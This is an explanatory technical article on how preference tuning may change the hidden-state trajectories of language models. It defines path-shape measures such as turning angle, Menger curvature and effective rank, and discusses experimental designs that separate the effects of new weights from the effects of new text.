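# Hidden-state trajectories of base and preference-tuned language models

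## What is a hidden-state trajectory, and what is preference tuning?

A hidden-state trajectory is the path that a language model's internal vectors trace as the model processes a text. Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a model using judgements of which response to a prompt is better. It visibly changes what a model writes, but its effect on the trajectory is harder to determine because tuning changes both the weights that produce the vectors and the text that the model generates and then processes.

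### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To explain the transformer, the standard architecture for such models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Counting each word as one token, that makes eight. (A real tokeniser may well split "didn't", and many models put a start marker in front.)

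The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, a small two-layer network, processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The vector is therefore a running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, usually called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, written $h_i^{(l)}$, is this running total as it leaves the layer. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

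*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 8B with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. On the chicken fragment, the model would produce 8 × 32 = 256 hidden states, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

The embedding of "it" holds nothing about chickens or roads. That information arrives through attention, which in simplified form computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

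Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when a "query" vector for token $i$ matches a "key" vector for token $j$. In the textbook's illustration, the largest weights for "it" are on "chicken" and "road", the two nouns the pronoun could refer to.

The limit $j \le i$ in the sum makes the attention causal, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin complete the sentence in two ways, with "was too tired" and "was too wide". A human reader settles what "it" meant on reaching the last word. The two versions share their first ten tokens, so the model's hidden states for those tokens, including "it", are the same at every layer. The hidden states first differ at the eleventh token, "tired" or "wide". Anything the model computes about the chicken from that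 word can appear only in the hidden states of that word and the tokens after it.

### Three uses of the word "trajectory"

The 256 vectors form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Fixing a layer and moving along the sentence gives the *token path*, which shows how the model's internal state changes as the text goes on. At layer 20, for example, this path has eight points, from "The" to "it". Fixing a token and moving up through the layers gives the *depth path*, which shows how the model builds a single prediction. For "it", this path has 33 points if one counts the embedding. The term "path" is slightly loose for the token path, because no single update carries the model from one point to the next. Each token's vector is updated layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens through attention.

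*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) studies the token path and suggests why it would have a regular shape. People plan speech and writing a few words at a time, so human text has a local continuity, and hidden states come to reflect it as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. This continuity sometimes breaks. The paper found that connectives such as "and" and "that", which open a new grammatical unit, were overrepresented among words that were easy to predict but fitted poorly with the direction of the preceding states. The "because" in the chicken sentence is plausibly another such break.

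A third use of "trajectory" concerns training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and one can run the same texts through each copy to see how its representations develop. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, did this for two families of open models during pretraining, and for the successive post-training stages of a third. At each checkpoint they took the last token's hidden state from many texts and measured how widely those states spread. What moves along such a trajectory is the model itself. The results bear on preference tuning, but they describe a cloud of final states and not the route from one token to the next. (Reinforcement learning has yet another "trajectory", the sequence of states and actions in one episode. For a language model, that is essentially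 the text it writes.)

The discussion below focuses on the token path, and "trajectory" or "path" without a qualifier means the token path. Researchers describe it by its shape, for instance how sharply it turns, rather than by its raw coordinates, because the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation changes individual coordinates but preserves distances and angles.

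### From base model to tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a large text collection. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, also starts with Bush's name, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Tülu 3's additional training included supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the difference cannot be attributed to preference tuning alone.

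**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example responses to instructions. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) .$$

This is the pretraining loss restricted to the response. It trains the model to imitate the dataset's answer token by token. When the model is in use, the corresponding parts are the *prompt segment*, the tokens the model receives, and the *generated segment*, the tokens it writes.

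**Reward modelling and RLHF.** The recipe that later work built on comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made from GPT-3. After SFT on about 13,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, then learned to give each response a score. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

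$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the target of all this training is itself noisy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model then writes its own responses, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

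$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The objective rewards responses that score highly and penalizes departures from a reference model. The KL divergence in the second term measures how much more probable the model's own responses are, on average, than they were under the reference. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the reference to increase its reward.

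The KL penalty normally uses the SFT model as its reference, so it does not keep the tuned model close to the *base* model. It also compares only output probabilities. Hidden states can change in any way that roughly preserves those probabilities, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in the trajectory.

InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The pair is a fairly clean comparison, but the standard InstructGPT models also received updates on ordinary pretraining text during the RLHF stage, which Ouyang and colleagues added to repair drops in performance on public benchmarks.

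**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the RLHF objective for a reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best model is the reference model with high-reward responses weighted up, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In practice nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible responses. But the reward-model loss uses only the *difference* between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting leaves a loss on the language model itself. Let $\rho_w$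 be the probability of the preferred response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)\big].$$

DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected response $y_l$, each measured against the reference model. Its gradient pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall even when both probabilities fall. DPO also usually starts from an SFT model rather than a base model. Where no SFT model was available to serve as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues made one by first fine-tuning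 on the preferred responses.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and applied RLVR after preference tuning. Because RLVR rewards correctness and involves no human preference, its effects need to be distinguished from those of RLHF. It also used far less data than the other stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, which Lambert puts at about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 RLVR prompts.

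The order of the stages has since become less settled. DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale RLVR before a round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. For such models, there may be no pair of checkpoints that isolates preference tuning. The label "instruct" on a released model means only that it has had some post-training, and comparing it with the base model measures the combined effect of all the post-training.

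### Why states on the prompt can change

The losses for SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not score the model on predicting the prompt. Lambert notes that implementations mask the prompt tokens out of the loss. This does not necessarily mean that tuning leaves the prompt's hidden states unchanged, or that only the generated segment is worth examining.

Preference tuning can also change the prompt's hidden states, because each layer of a transformer applies the same feedforward network and attention matrices at every token position. An update that makes "The capital of France is Paris" a more likely answer changes the matrices that also process the question. The gradient also flows back to the prompt through attention. Each response token draws on the prompt's hidden states, so if encoding the question differently would make the preferred answer more probable, the gradient pushes the weights towards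 that encoding.

How far the states move has to be measured, but there is reason to expect modest shifts, because fine-tuning starts from a capable model and takes small steps. For example, OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The prompt segment is convenient for comparing models because, under causal attention, its states cannot depend on the reply. If two models receive exactly the same prompt tokens, any difference between their prompt paths comes from the weights. Tuned models often receive the prompt inside a chat template, a wrapper of extra marker tokens, and then the tokens are not the same. In the generated segment, differences can also come from the text, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Soon after Bush's name, the base model and Tülu 3 are processing different words,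 so their paths would differ from there on even if their weights were identical.

Does tuning change the path itself, then, or only the text that produces it, or both? Let $S(\theta, t)$ be some measure of path shape, such as the average turning angle, for a model with weights $\theta$ on text $t$. If the base model $\theta_0$ writes $t_0$ and the tuned model $\theta_1$ writes $t_1$, the difference that an observer sees splits into two parts:

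$$S(\theta_1,t_1) - S(\theta_0,t_0) = \underbrace{S(\theta_1,t_0) - S(\theta_0,t_0)}_{\text{same text, new weights}} + \underbrace{S(\theta_1,t_1) - S(\theta_1,t_0)}_{\text{same weights, new text}} .$$

Researchers can measure the effect of the new weights by teacher forcing, which means running both models over the same fixed text and recording their hidden states. A study that only compares the models on their own replies measures the combined effect of the new weights and the different text. That combined effect could be large even if tuning has not changed the trajectory on any given text, and it could be close to zero if the weights and the text have changed the trajectory's shape in opposite directions.

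## How is the shape of a path measured?

Separating the effect of new weights from the effect of new text requires choosing $S$, the number that measures a path's shape. Researchers use about a dozen such measures and call several of them "curvature". The same change in the hidden states can affect one measure without affecting another.

### Steps, distances and angles

Let $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ be the hidden states of $n$ successive tokens at one layer. The step from one token to the next is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the step length $\lVert v_k \rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two states. The path length is the sum of the step lengths. The displacement is the distance from the first state to the last, whatever route the path took. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, divide displacement by path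 length to get the directness:

$$D = \frac{\lVert x_n - x_1 \rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lVert v_k \rVert}.$$

A path that runs straight ahead has a directness of 1, and a path that ends where it began has a directness of 0.

A path in the plane through (0,0), (3,0), (3,4) and (6,8) has steps of length 3, 4 and 5, so its length is 12. The last point is 10 from the first, so the directness is 10/12, or about 0.83.

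The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next:

$$\theta_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}\right).$$

A turn of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it reverses direction. In the example, the step (3,0) is at right angles to (0,4), so the first turn is 90°. For (0,4) and (3,4), the dot product is 16 and the product of the lengths is 20, so the cosine is 0.8 and the turn is 36.9°. The average of the two turns is 63.4°.

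Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took this measure from vision research, where the points were successive video frames, and applied it to sentences in GPT-2 models, which have had no post-training. They reported the average angle at each layer minus the average at the first layer, so a negative number means the network has straightened the sentence's path. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number means straighter. Either subtraction has a drawback for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because if tuning changed the angle at the first layer but not at the middle layers, the reported values for the middle layers would still shift.

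An average over a whole text also doesn't show where the path bends. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses one value per token, the mean of the three most recent turning angles, so each value depends on that token and the four before it.

Menger curvature brings in the size of the steps. Any three points that are not on one line lie on exactly one circle, and the Menger curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius. For a triangle with sides $a$, $b$, $c$ and area $K$,

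$$\kappa = \frac{4K}{abc}.$$

The first three points of the example form a 3-4-5 triangle with area 6, so $\kappa = 24/60 = 0.40$. The last three form a triangle with sides 4, 5 and 8.54, also with area 6, so $\kappa = 0.14$. Menger curvature rises when the turn is sharper or when the same turn happens over a shorter distance. It can be zero even when a path reverses. For example, a path that goes three units right and then two units back has a turning angle of 180°, but its three points lie on one line, so the triangle has no area.

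Gjølbye and colleagues use both directness and curvature variability, which is the standard deviation of the Menger curvature along the path. A low variability means the path bends evenly, but it may still bend a lot. A circular arc has a variability of zero, just as a straight line does.

All of these values depend on which tokens the researcher keeps. Gjølbye and colleagues record every tenth state, which is sensible for long outputs. But dropping (3,0) from the example leaves three points on a straight line, with a directness of 1 and no turn. If the endpoints stay, dropping points cannot lengthen the path, so directness either rises or stays the same. Turning angles can rise or fall. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, dropped some of the states of WavLM, a speech model, and found larger angles at every layer.

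### What happens when the states grow

Doubling every coordinate in the example gives a path length of 24 and a displacement of 20. The directness stays at 0.83, and the angles stay at 90° and 36.9°. The Menger curvatures halve to 0.20 and 0.07, and the curvature variability also halves.

Menger curvature depends on the overall size, or norm, of the hidden states, which can change without much effect on the model. GPT-2's layers, like those of most later models, rescale each state to a standard size before processing it (layer normalisation). If preference tuning made every state at some layer 10% longer and changed nothing else, the average Menger curvature would fall by 9%, and a researcher could easily mistake that for straightening.

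The scale of hidden states can differ enormously between models. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) measured the depth paths of two unrelated models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, using a curvature with the same dependence on size. On neutral prompts, the average was 0.0000372 for Gemma and 0.0743 for Llama, a factor of about 2,000. The same changes of wording also altered Gemma's step lengths 400 to 600 times as much as Llama's. Much of the gap in curvature is therefore probably due to the difference in scale, so it doesn't show that Gemma's paths are 2,000 times straighter.

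Hosseini and colleagues remove the problem by rescaling each step to length 1 before they compute the Menger curvature. With two sides of the triangle fixed at 1, the formula reduces to

$$\kappa = 2\sin(\theta/2),$$

which gives 1.41 and 0.63 for the two turns in the example, and 2 for a complete reversal. The price is that nothing remains in the formula except the turning angle. Hosseini and colleagues present the result as a complementary measure, and it did agree with the turning angle in their experiments, but the two could hardly have disagreed by much.

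Gjølbye and colleagues instead compute the rank correlation between curvature variability and problem difficulty separately within each model, so a uniform change of scale does not affect the result. These remedies do not work if tuning lengthens the states of some tokens more than others, because the angles and the directness can then change as well.

### How sharply does a random path turn?

Whether an average turning angle of 85° means a path is very crooked depends on how much a path with no structure would turn. That amount is not obvious in a space with thousands of dimensions.

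Suppose first that the states are unrelated to one another, each an independent draw from the same distribution. Measure them from their common mean and write $s^2$ for their average squared length. In high dimension two independent draws are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero, and

$$v_1 \cdot v_2 = (x_2 - x_1)\cdot(x_3 - x_2) = x_2\cdot x_3 - x_2\cdot x_2 - x_1\cdot x_3 + x_1\cdot x_2 \approx -s^2 .$$

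By the same reasoning, each step has a squared length of about $2s^2$, so the cosine is about $-\tfrac12$ and the angle about 120°. The angle exceeds 90° because both steps share the middle point $x_2$, and wherever that point lies, the next step tends to lead back towards the centre.

In a random walk, each state is the previous one plus an independent random step. The dot product of two steps is then close to zero, so the angle between them is about 90°. *Direct Sampling of Confined Polygons in Linear Time* (2025) gives exactly 90° as the expected angle. With many dimensions, individual angles are also close to 90°. If the steps spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the cosine typically differs from zero by only 1/64, which puts the angle within one degree of 90°. Real hidden states spread unevenly, so individual angles vary more.

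Xu and colleagues derived a formula that joins the two cases. If each state is $\phi$ times the previous state plus fresh noise, the average angle is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\phi - 1}{2}\right),$$

which is 120° for $\phi = 0$ and 90° for $\phi = 1$. States that change slowly can therefore bring the angle down to 90° but no further. An average below 90° requires successive steps to point in similar directions.

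A path can head steadily in one direction while turning by 90° on average. Suppose the states advance by a fixed step of length $u$, and each token's state also includes its own independent component with squared length $u^2$. The dot product of two neighbouring steps then averages $u^2 - u^2 = 0$, as in a random walk. But after 100 steps, the advancing path has a directness (net displacement divided by path length) of about 0.58, compared with about 0.10 for the random walk. The random walk's steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so its displacement grows only as the square root of their number. *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (2022) makes this result precise.

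If tuning lowers the average turning angle, the states may be moving in a more consistent direction, or the part of each state specific to its token may have shrunk. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with brain scans of people listening to stories. Measurement noise biased the angles computed directly from the data, so they had to infer the angles from how slowly the responses changed. Hidden states contain no measurement noise, but anything that varies independently from token to token affects the angle in the same way.

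The 120° baseline also applies if one shuffles the recorded states of a text. For their control, Hosseini and colleagues instead shuffled the tokens and ran the model on the scrambled text, so the model computed new states.

### Measures that ignore the order

Some measures ignore the order of the hidden states and treat them as a cloud of points. Visiting the four example points in the order (0,0), (6,8), (3,0), (3,4) raises the path length from 12 to 22.5 and lowers the directness from 0.83 to 0.22, but it doesn't change these measures.

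Effective rank describes how many dimensions a cloud uses. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. With $p_i$ for the share of the total variance along direction $i$, the effective rank, often called RankMe, is

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, because the second direction contributes little. The four example points, which lie close to a line, have an effective rank of 1.25.

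Hosseini and colleagues use the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which puts more weight on the largest shares. It also gives 2 for the even split but only 1.22 for the uneven one, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable. They also compute an elongation, 1 minus the ratio of the second-largest variance to the largest, which is 0 for the even split and 0.89 for the uneven one.

Spectral decay, written $\alpha$ or α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variances fall when ranked from largest to smallest. Li and colleagues fit a power law in which the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A larger $\alpha$ goes with a smaller effective rank. Unlike effective rank, $\alpha$ does not depend on how many numbers each vector holds,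 which helps when comparing models of different widths.

All these measures depend on which points make up the cloud. Li and colleagues compute the effective rank of last-token states, which measures how much the model's representations vary across texts. Hosseini and colleagues use the states of seven successive tokens within one text. Seven points can vary in at most six directions, however many dimensions the model has. Tuning could well make a model's states vary more across texts but less within each text.

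Other measures start from the distances between states. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, ask how nearly those distances resemble distances in a tree, where only one route joins any two points. Four points split into two pairs in three possible ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs, and sort the sums so that $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le s_{(3)}$. In a tree the two largest sums are always equal. The four-point hyperbolicity is half the gap between them:

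$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{(3)} - s_{(2)}\big).$$

The corners of a square with side 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, so $\delta = 0.41$. Since $\delta$ grows with the size of the states, Yang and colleagues divide it by the largest distance in the set, which gives 0.29 for the square. A *lower* value means a more tree-like set, despite the name. The triangle inequality limits this ratio to 0.5, but the paper reports medians of up to 0.996 in middle layers. The printed formula cannot produce those values, so they can at most be compared with one another.

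Ollivier-Ricci curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked states in a graph, and doesn't measure how a path bends. Researchers first link each state to its few nearest neighbours to form the graph. The calculation is then like taking sand spread evenly over one state's neighbours and moving it along the links until it is spread evenly over the other's. If the grains must travel less on average than the distance between the two states, the curvature is positive. This happens inside a tight cluster, where the two states share most of their neighbours and little sand has to move. If the grains must travel further, the curvature is negative, as it is for a link that bridges two separate clusters. The result depends on how many neighbours the researcher chooses to link.

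### From the token path to the whole grid

The path measures above all stay at one layer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure change in both directions of the token-by-layer grid. For token $t$ at layer $l$ they compute

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^{(l)} - h_{t-1}^{(l)} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^{(l)} - h_t^{(l-1)} \rVert .$$

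The values of $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ at a fixed layer are the step lengths of a token path, and the values of $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ for a fixed token are the step lengths of a depth path.

Furuya and Tanimura compared the generated segments of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, after rescaling all answers to the same length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ was larger for right answers, mainly near the end of the text and across many of the higher layers. $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ also differed late in the text, but in only a few layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacks that reasoning training, showed little difference in either measure. The contrast between the models cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone, because they come from different developers, differ more than tenfold in size, and neither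 derives from the other.

They then combined both kinds of change in one score, StALT:

$$\text{StALT} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\Big(\sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]\Big), \qquad w_{t,l} \propto e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]/\tau} .$$

For each token after the first, the inner sum is a weighted average, over all layers, of the change since the previous token. The weights $w_{t,l}$ sum to 1 for each token and are largest for the layers that altered it most. The score is the mean of these sums over the text. Across five reasoning models, the gap in score between right and wrong answers was widest on mathematics and narrower on questions that mainly test knowledge. The number of tokens in an answer predicted correctness about as well as StALT did, so StALT may merely reflect length. In the one test of this, with Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, StALT still separated right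 from wrong among answers of similar length.

The StALT score is unusually sensitive to the scale of the hidden states. Furuya and Tanimura set $\tau = 1$, so two layers with changes of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If every state doubled, the weights would become 0.88 and 0.12. Scaling the states therefore changes both the sizes that StALT averages and the weight it gives each layer.

Studies of the depth path mostly reuse the token-path formulas. Each step on a depth path is what one layer added to the residual stream, so a turning angle compares the contributions of two neighbouring layers. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, followed the words of one 69-word paragraph through BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They took 90° as the random baseline and found the sharpest bending at the word "to".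 They measured the whole path by dividing its length by its chord, which gives the reciprocal of directness (1.2 for the worked example). *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) replaces the angle with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle. A turn of 90° counts as 1 and a turn of 36.9° as 0.2, so a few sharp bends dominate the average.

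Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, averaged the states of all tokens in a prompt at each layer and tracked that average from layer to layer. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The paths turned by 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer (41° to 48°) for prompts that called for multi-step reasoning, 0.54 to 0.61 for analogies, and 0.27 to 0.31 (15° to 18°) for small variations in wording. These differences nearly vanished in untrained networks. In all three models, the state changed direction quickly in the first quarter of the layers, slowly in the middle half, and somewhat faster again at the end.

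Pandey and colleagues conclude that curvature tracks the complexity of the computation. They find a large difference between simple and complex prompts, but some of it may come from how they extracted the states, because for prompts about a single word, such as "cat", they used the state of that word alone instead of an average over tokens. They also report that the two senses of an ambiguous word such as "bank" move apart with depth, by a factor of 5.6 in GPT-2. The caption of the corresponding figure gives 6.5 and refers to "mock data", so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

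Manson's work on Gemma and Llama uses a different measure of distance, based on how much a movement changes the model's output scores for each possible next token. A movement that would hardly alter those scores counts as short. The measure depends on the model's own output matrix, so if tuning changes that matrix, the base and tuned models have different measures of distance unless one applies the base model's measure to both.

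Manson took 20 neutral sentences and gave each an emotional, moral or other slant, for example by changing "practice your delivery repeatedly" to "practice your delivery desperately". Strong positive variants altered Llama's curvature more than moderate ones did (0.0085 against 0.0063). Strong and moderate negative variants did not reliably differ, and Gemma showed no reliable difference between strong and moderate variants either. Across prompts, Llama's paths had lower curvature where their steps were longer, with a correlation of −0.89. Manson suggests that the model trades off moving farther against changing direction, but the curvature formula gives smaller values for longer steps, which would produce a negative correlation on its own.

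In the same experiments, curvature had little correlation with the change of direction between layers (−0.01 in Llama and −0.28 in Gemma). When Manson first projected the states into a few dimensions with UMAP, a common method for plotting such data, the angles in the projection matched those in the full space poorly (correlations of 0.47 and −0.25). A path can therefore look straight in a plot when it is crooked in the full space, or the reverse.

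### What each measure ignores

| Measure | What it ignores | If every state doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | The direction of the step | Doubles |
| Path length | All directions, and where the path ends | Doubles |
| Displacement | Everything between the first and last states | Doubles |
| Directness | Whether the detour is one wide bend or many small ones | No change |
| Turning angle | Step lengths, and whether successive turns cancel out | No change |
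| Menger curvature | Exact reversals with unequal steps; it also mixes sharp turns with short steps | Halves |
| Menger curvature on unit steps | Step lengths | No change |
| Curvature variability | The average amount of bending, and the order of the bends | Halves |
| Effective rank, participation ratio | The order of the states, and their total spread | No change |
| Spectral decay | The order of the states, and their total spread | No change |
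| Four-point hyperbolicity, divided by the largest distance | The order of the states, and their overall size | No change |
| Ollivier-Ricci curvature | The order of the states, and distances between states that the graph does not link | No change |
| StALT | The direction of every change, and when in the text it happened | Rises, but not by a fixed factor |

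## What must be held equal when two models' paths are compared?

Two models usually answer the same question with different wording, length and formatting. Each of these differences can change the shape of a path, regardless of how tuning changed the weights. To find the effect of tuning, a researcher has to hold these factors equal or measure their effects.

### Who wrote the text and who reads it

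The earlier method of splitting the gap between two models into an effect of the weights and an effect of the text needs only three measurements. Adding a fourth, the base model reading the tuned model's text, completes a crossed design, in which each model reads both its own text and the other's.

Suppose the average turning angles came out like this. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

| | Base model's text | Tuned model's text |
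|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 110° | 104° |
| Tuned model reads | 106° | 98° |

When each model reads its own text, the angle is 110° for the base model and 98° for the tuned model, a gap of 12°. Changing only the weights from base to tuned, with the base model's text held fixed, lowers the angle by 4°. Changing only the text, with the base weights held fixed, lowers it by 6°. The remaining 2° is an interaction, because switching to the tuned model's text lowers the angle by 8° in the tuned model but by only 6° in the base model.

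Without the fourth measurement, the interaction is counted as part of one of the other effects. A researcher who changes the weights first, then the text, gets 4° for the weights and 8° for the text. Changing the text first gives 6° for each. Both splits are correct, but the first suggests that tuning works mainly through the text, and the second that the weights matter just as much. It's safer to report all four measurements.

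The closest existing experiment measured next-token entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token), not path shape. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five instruct models answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and gave all the answers to both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Meta made the Instruct version from the base with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The Instruct model was clearly less uncertain on its own answers than on those of the other four models, while the base model was about equally uncertain on all five sets. The effect of changing the text therefore depended on which weights were used. The texts did not include the base model's own writing, so the crossed design is incomplete.

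Each of the five instruct models was run on the answers of all five, and each had its lowest entropy on its own, so the effect is not simply due to Llama's answers being easy to predict. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats.) A crossed comparison of two small models could therefore find no interaction and be misleading about larger ones.

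G. and Lindsey also sorted the hidden states at layer 21 by quantities such as how surprising the latest token was, averaged the states within each band, and compared the directions in which the averages lay. When the base and Instruct models read the same web text, the directions broadly agreed, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one of the eight quantities. When the Instruct model instead read its own chat answers, its cosines with the base model on web text were all negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. That comparison changes the author, genre and formatting together. In a control, they replaced the Instruct model's own turns with those of a small Qwen model, keeping the Instruct model and the chat format fixed. The directions were still nearly at right angles, so authorship, or something that goes with it such as predictability, explains much of the difference.

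The averages changed direction, but it is less clear whether their arrangement also changed. The appendix reports a similarity of at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is unaffected by rotation. The main text reports 0.2 to 0.5 for what appears to be the same comparison. If the appendix is right, the averages mostly rotated. Turning angles and directness are also unaffected by rotation, so they might hardly change in that case.

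Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, filled all four cells, but they used two reasoning models from different developers, Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think, neither of which derives from the other. They gave the models image captions with an instruction to imagine the scene. At each token, they measured how closely the similarities between the captions' hidden states matched the similarities between the images. On Qwen3's own text, this match went through recognisable phases as the model wrote a preamble, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and then described the scene. The phases disappeared when a model read text it had not written.

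The two models reacted differently to each other's text. On OLMo3's text, the match between Qwen3's states and the images improved at first and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. In one answer, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. OLMo3's states matched the images better on Qwen3's text than on its own.

A few words can be enough to change the hidden states. With Qwen3's thinking mode off, Wang and colleagues put "Let me recall what I know" in front of an answer, and the match rose sharply before anything about the scene had appeared in the text. If tuning gives a model a stock opening phrase, that phrase could change its path even if the old and new weights would produce the same states from any given text.

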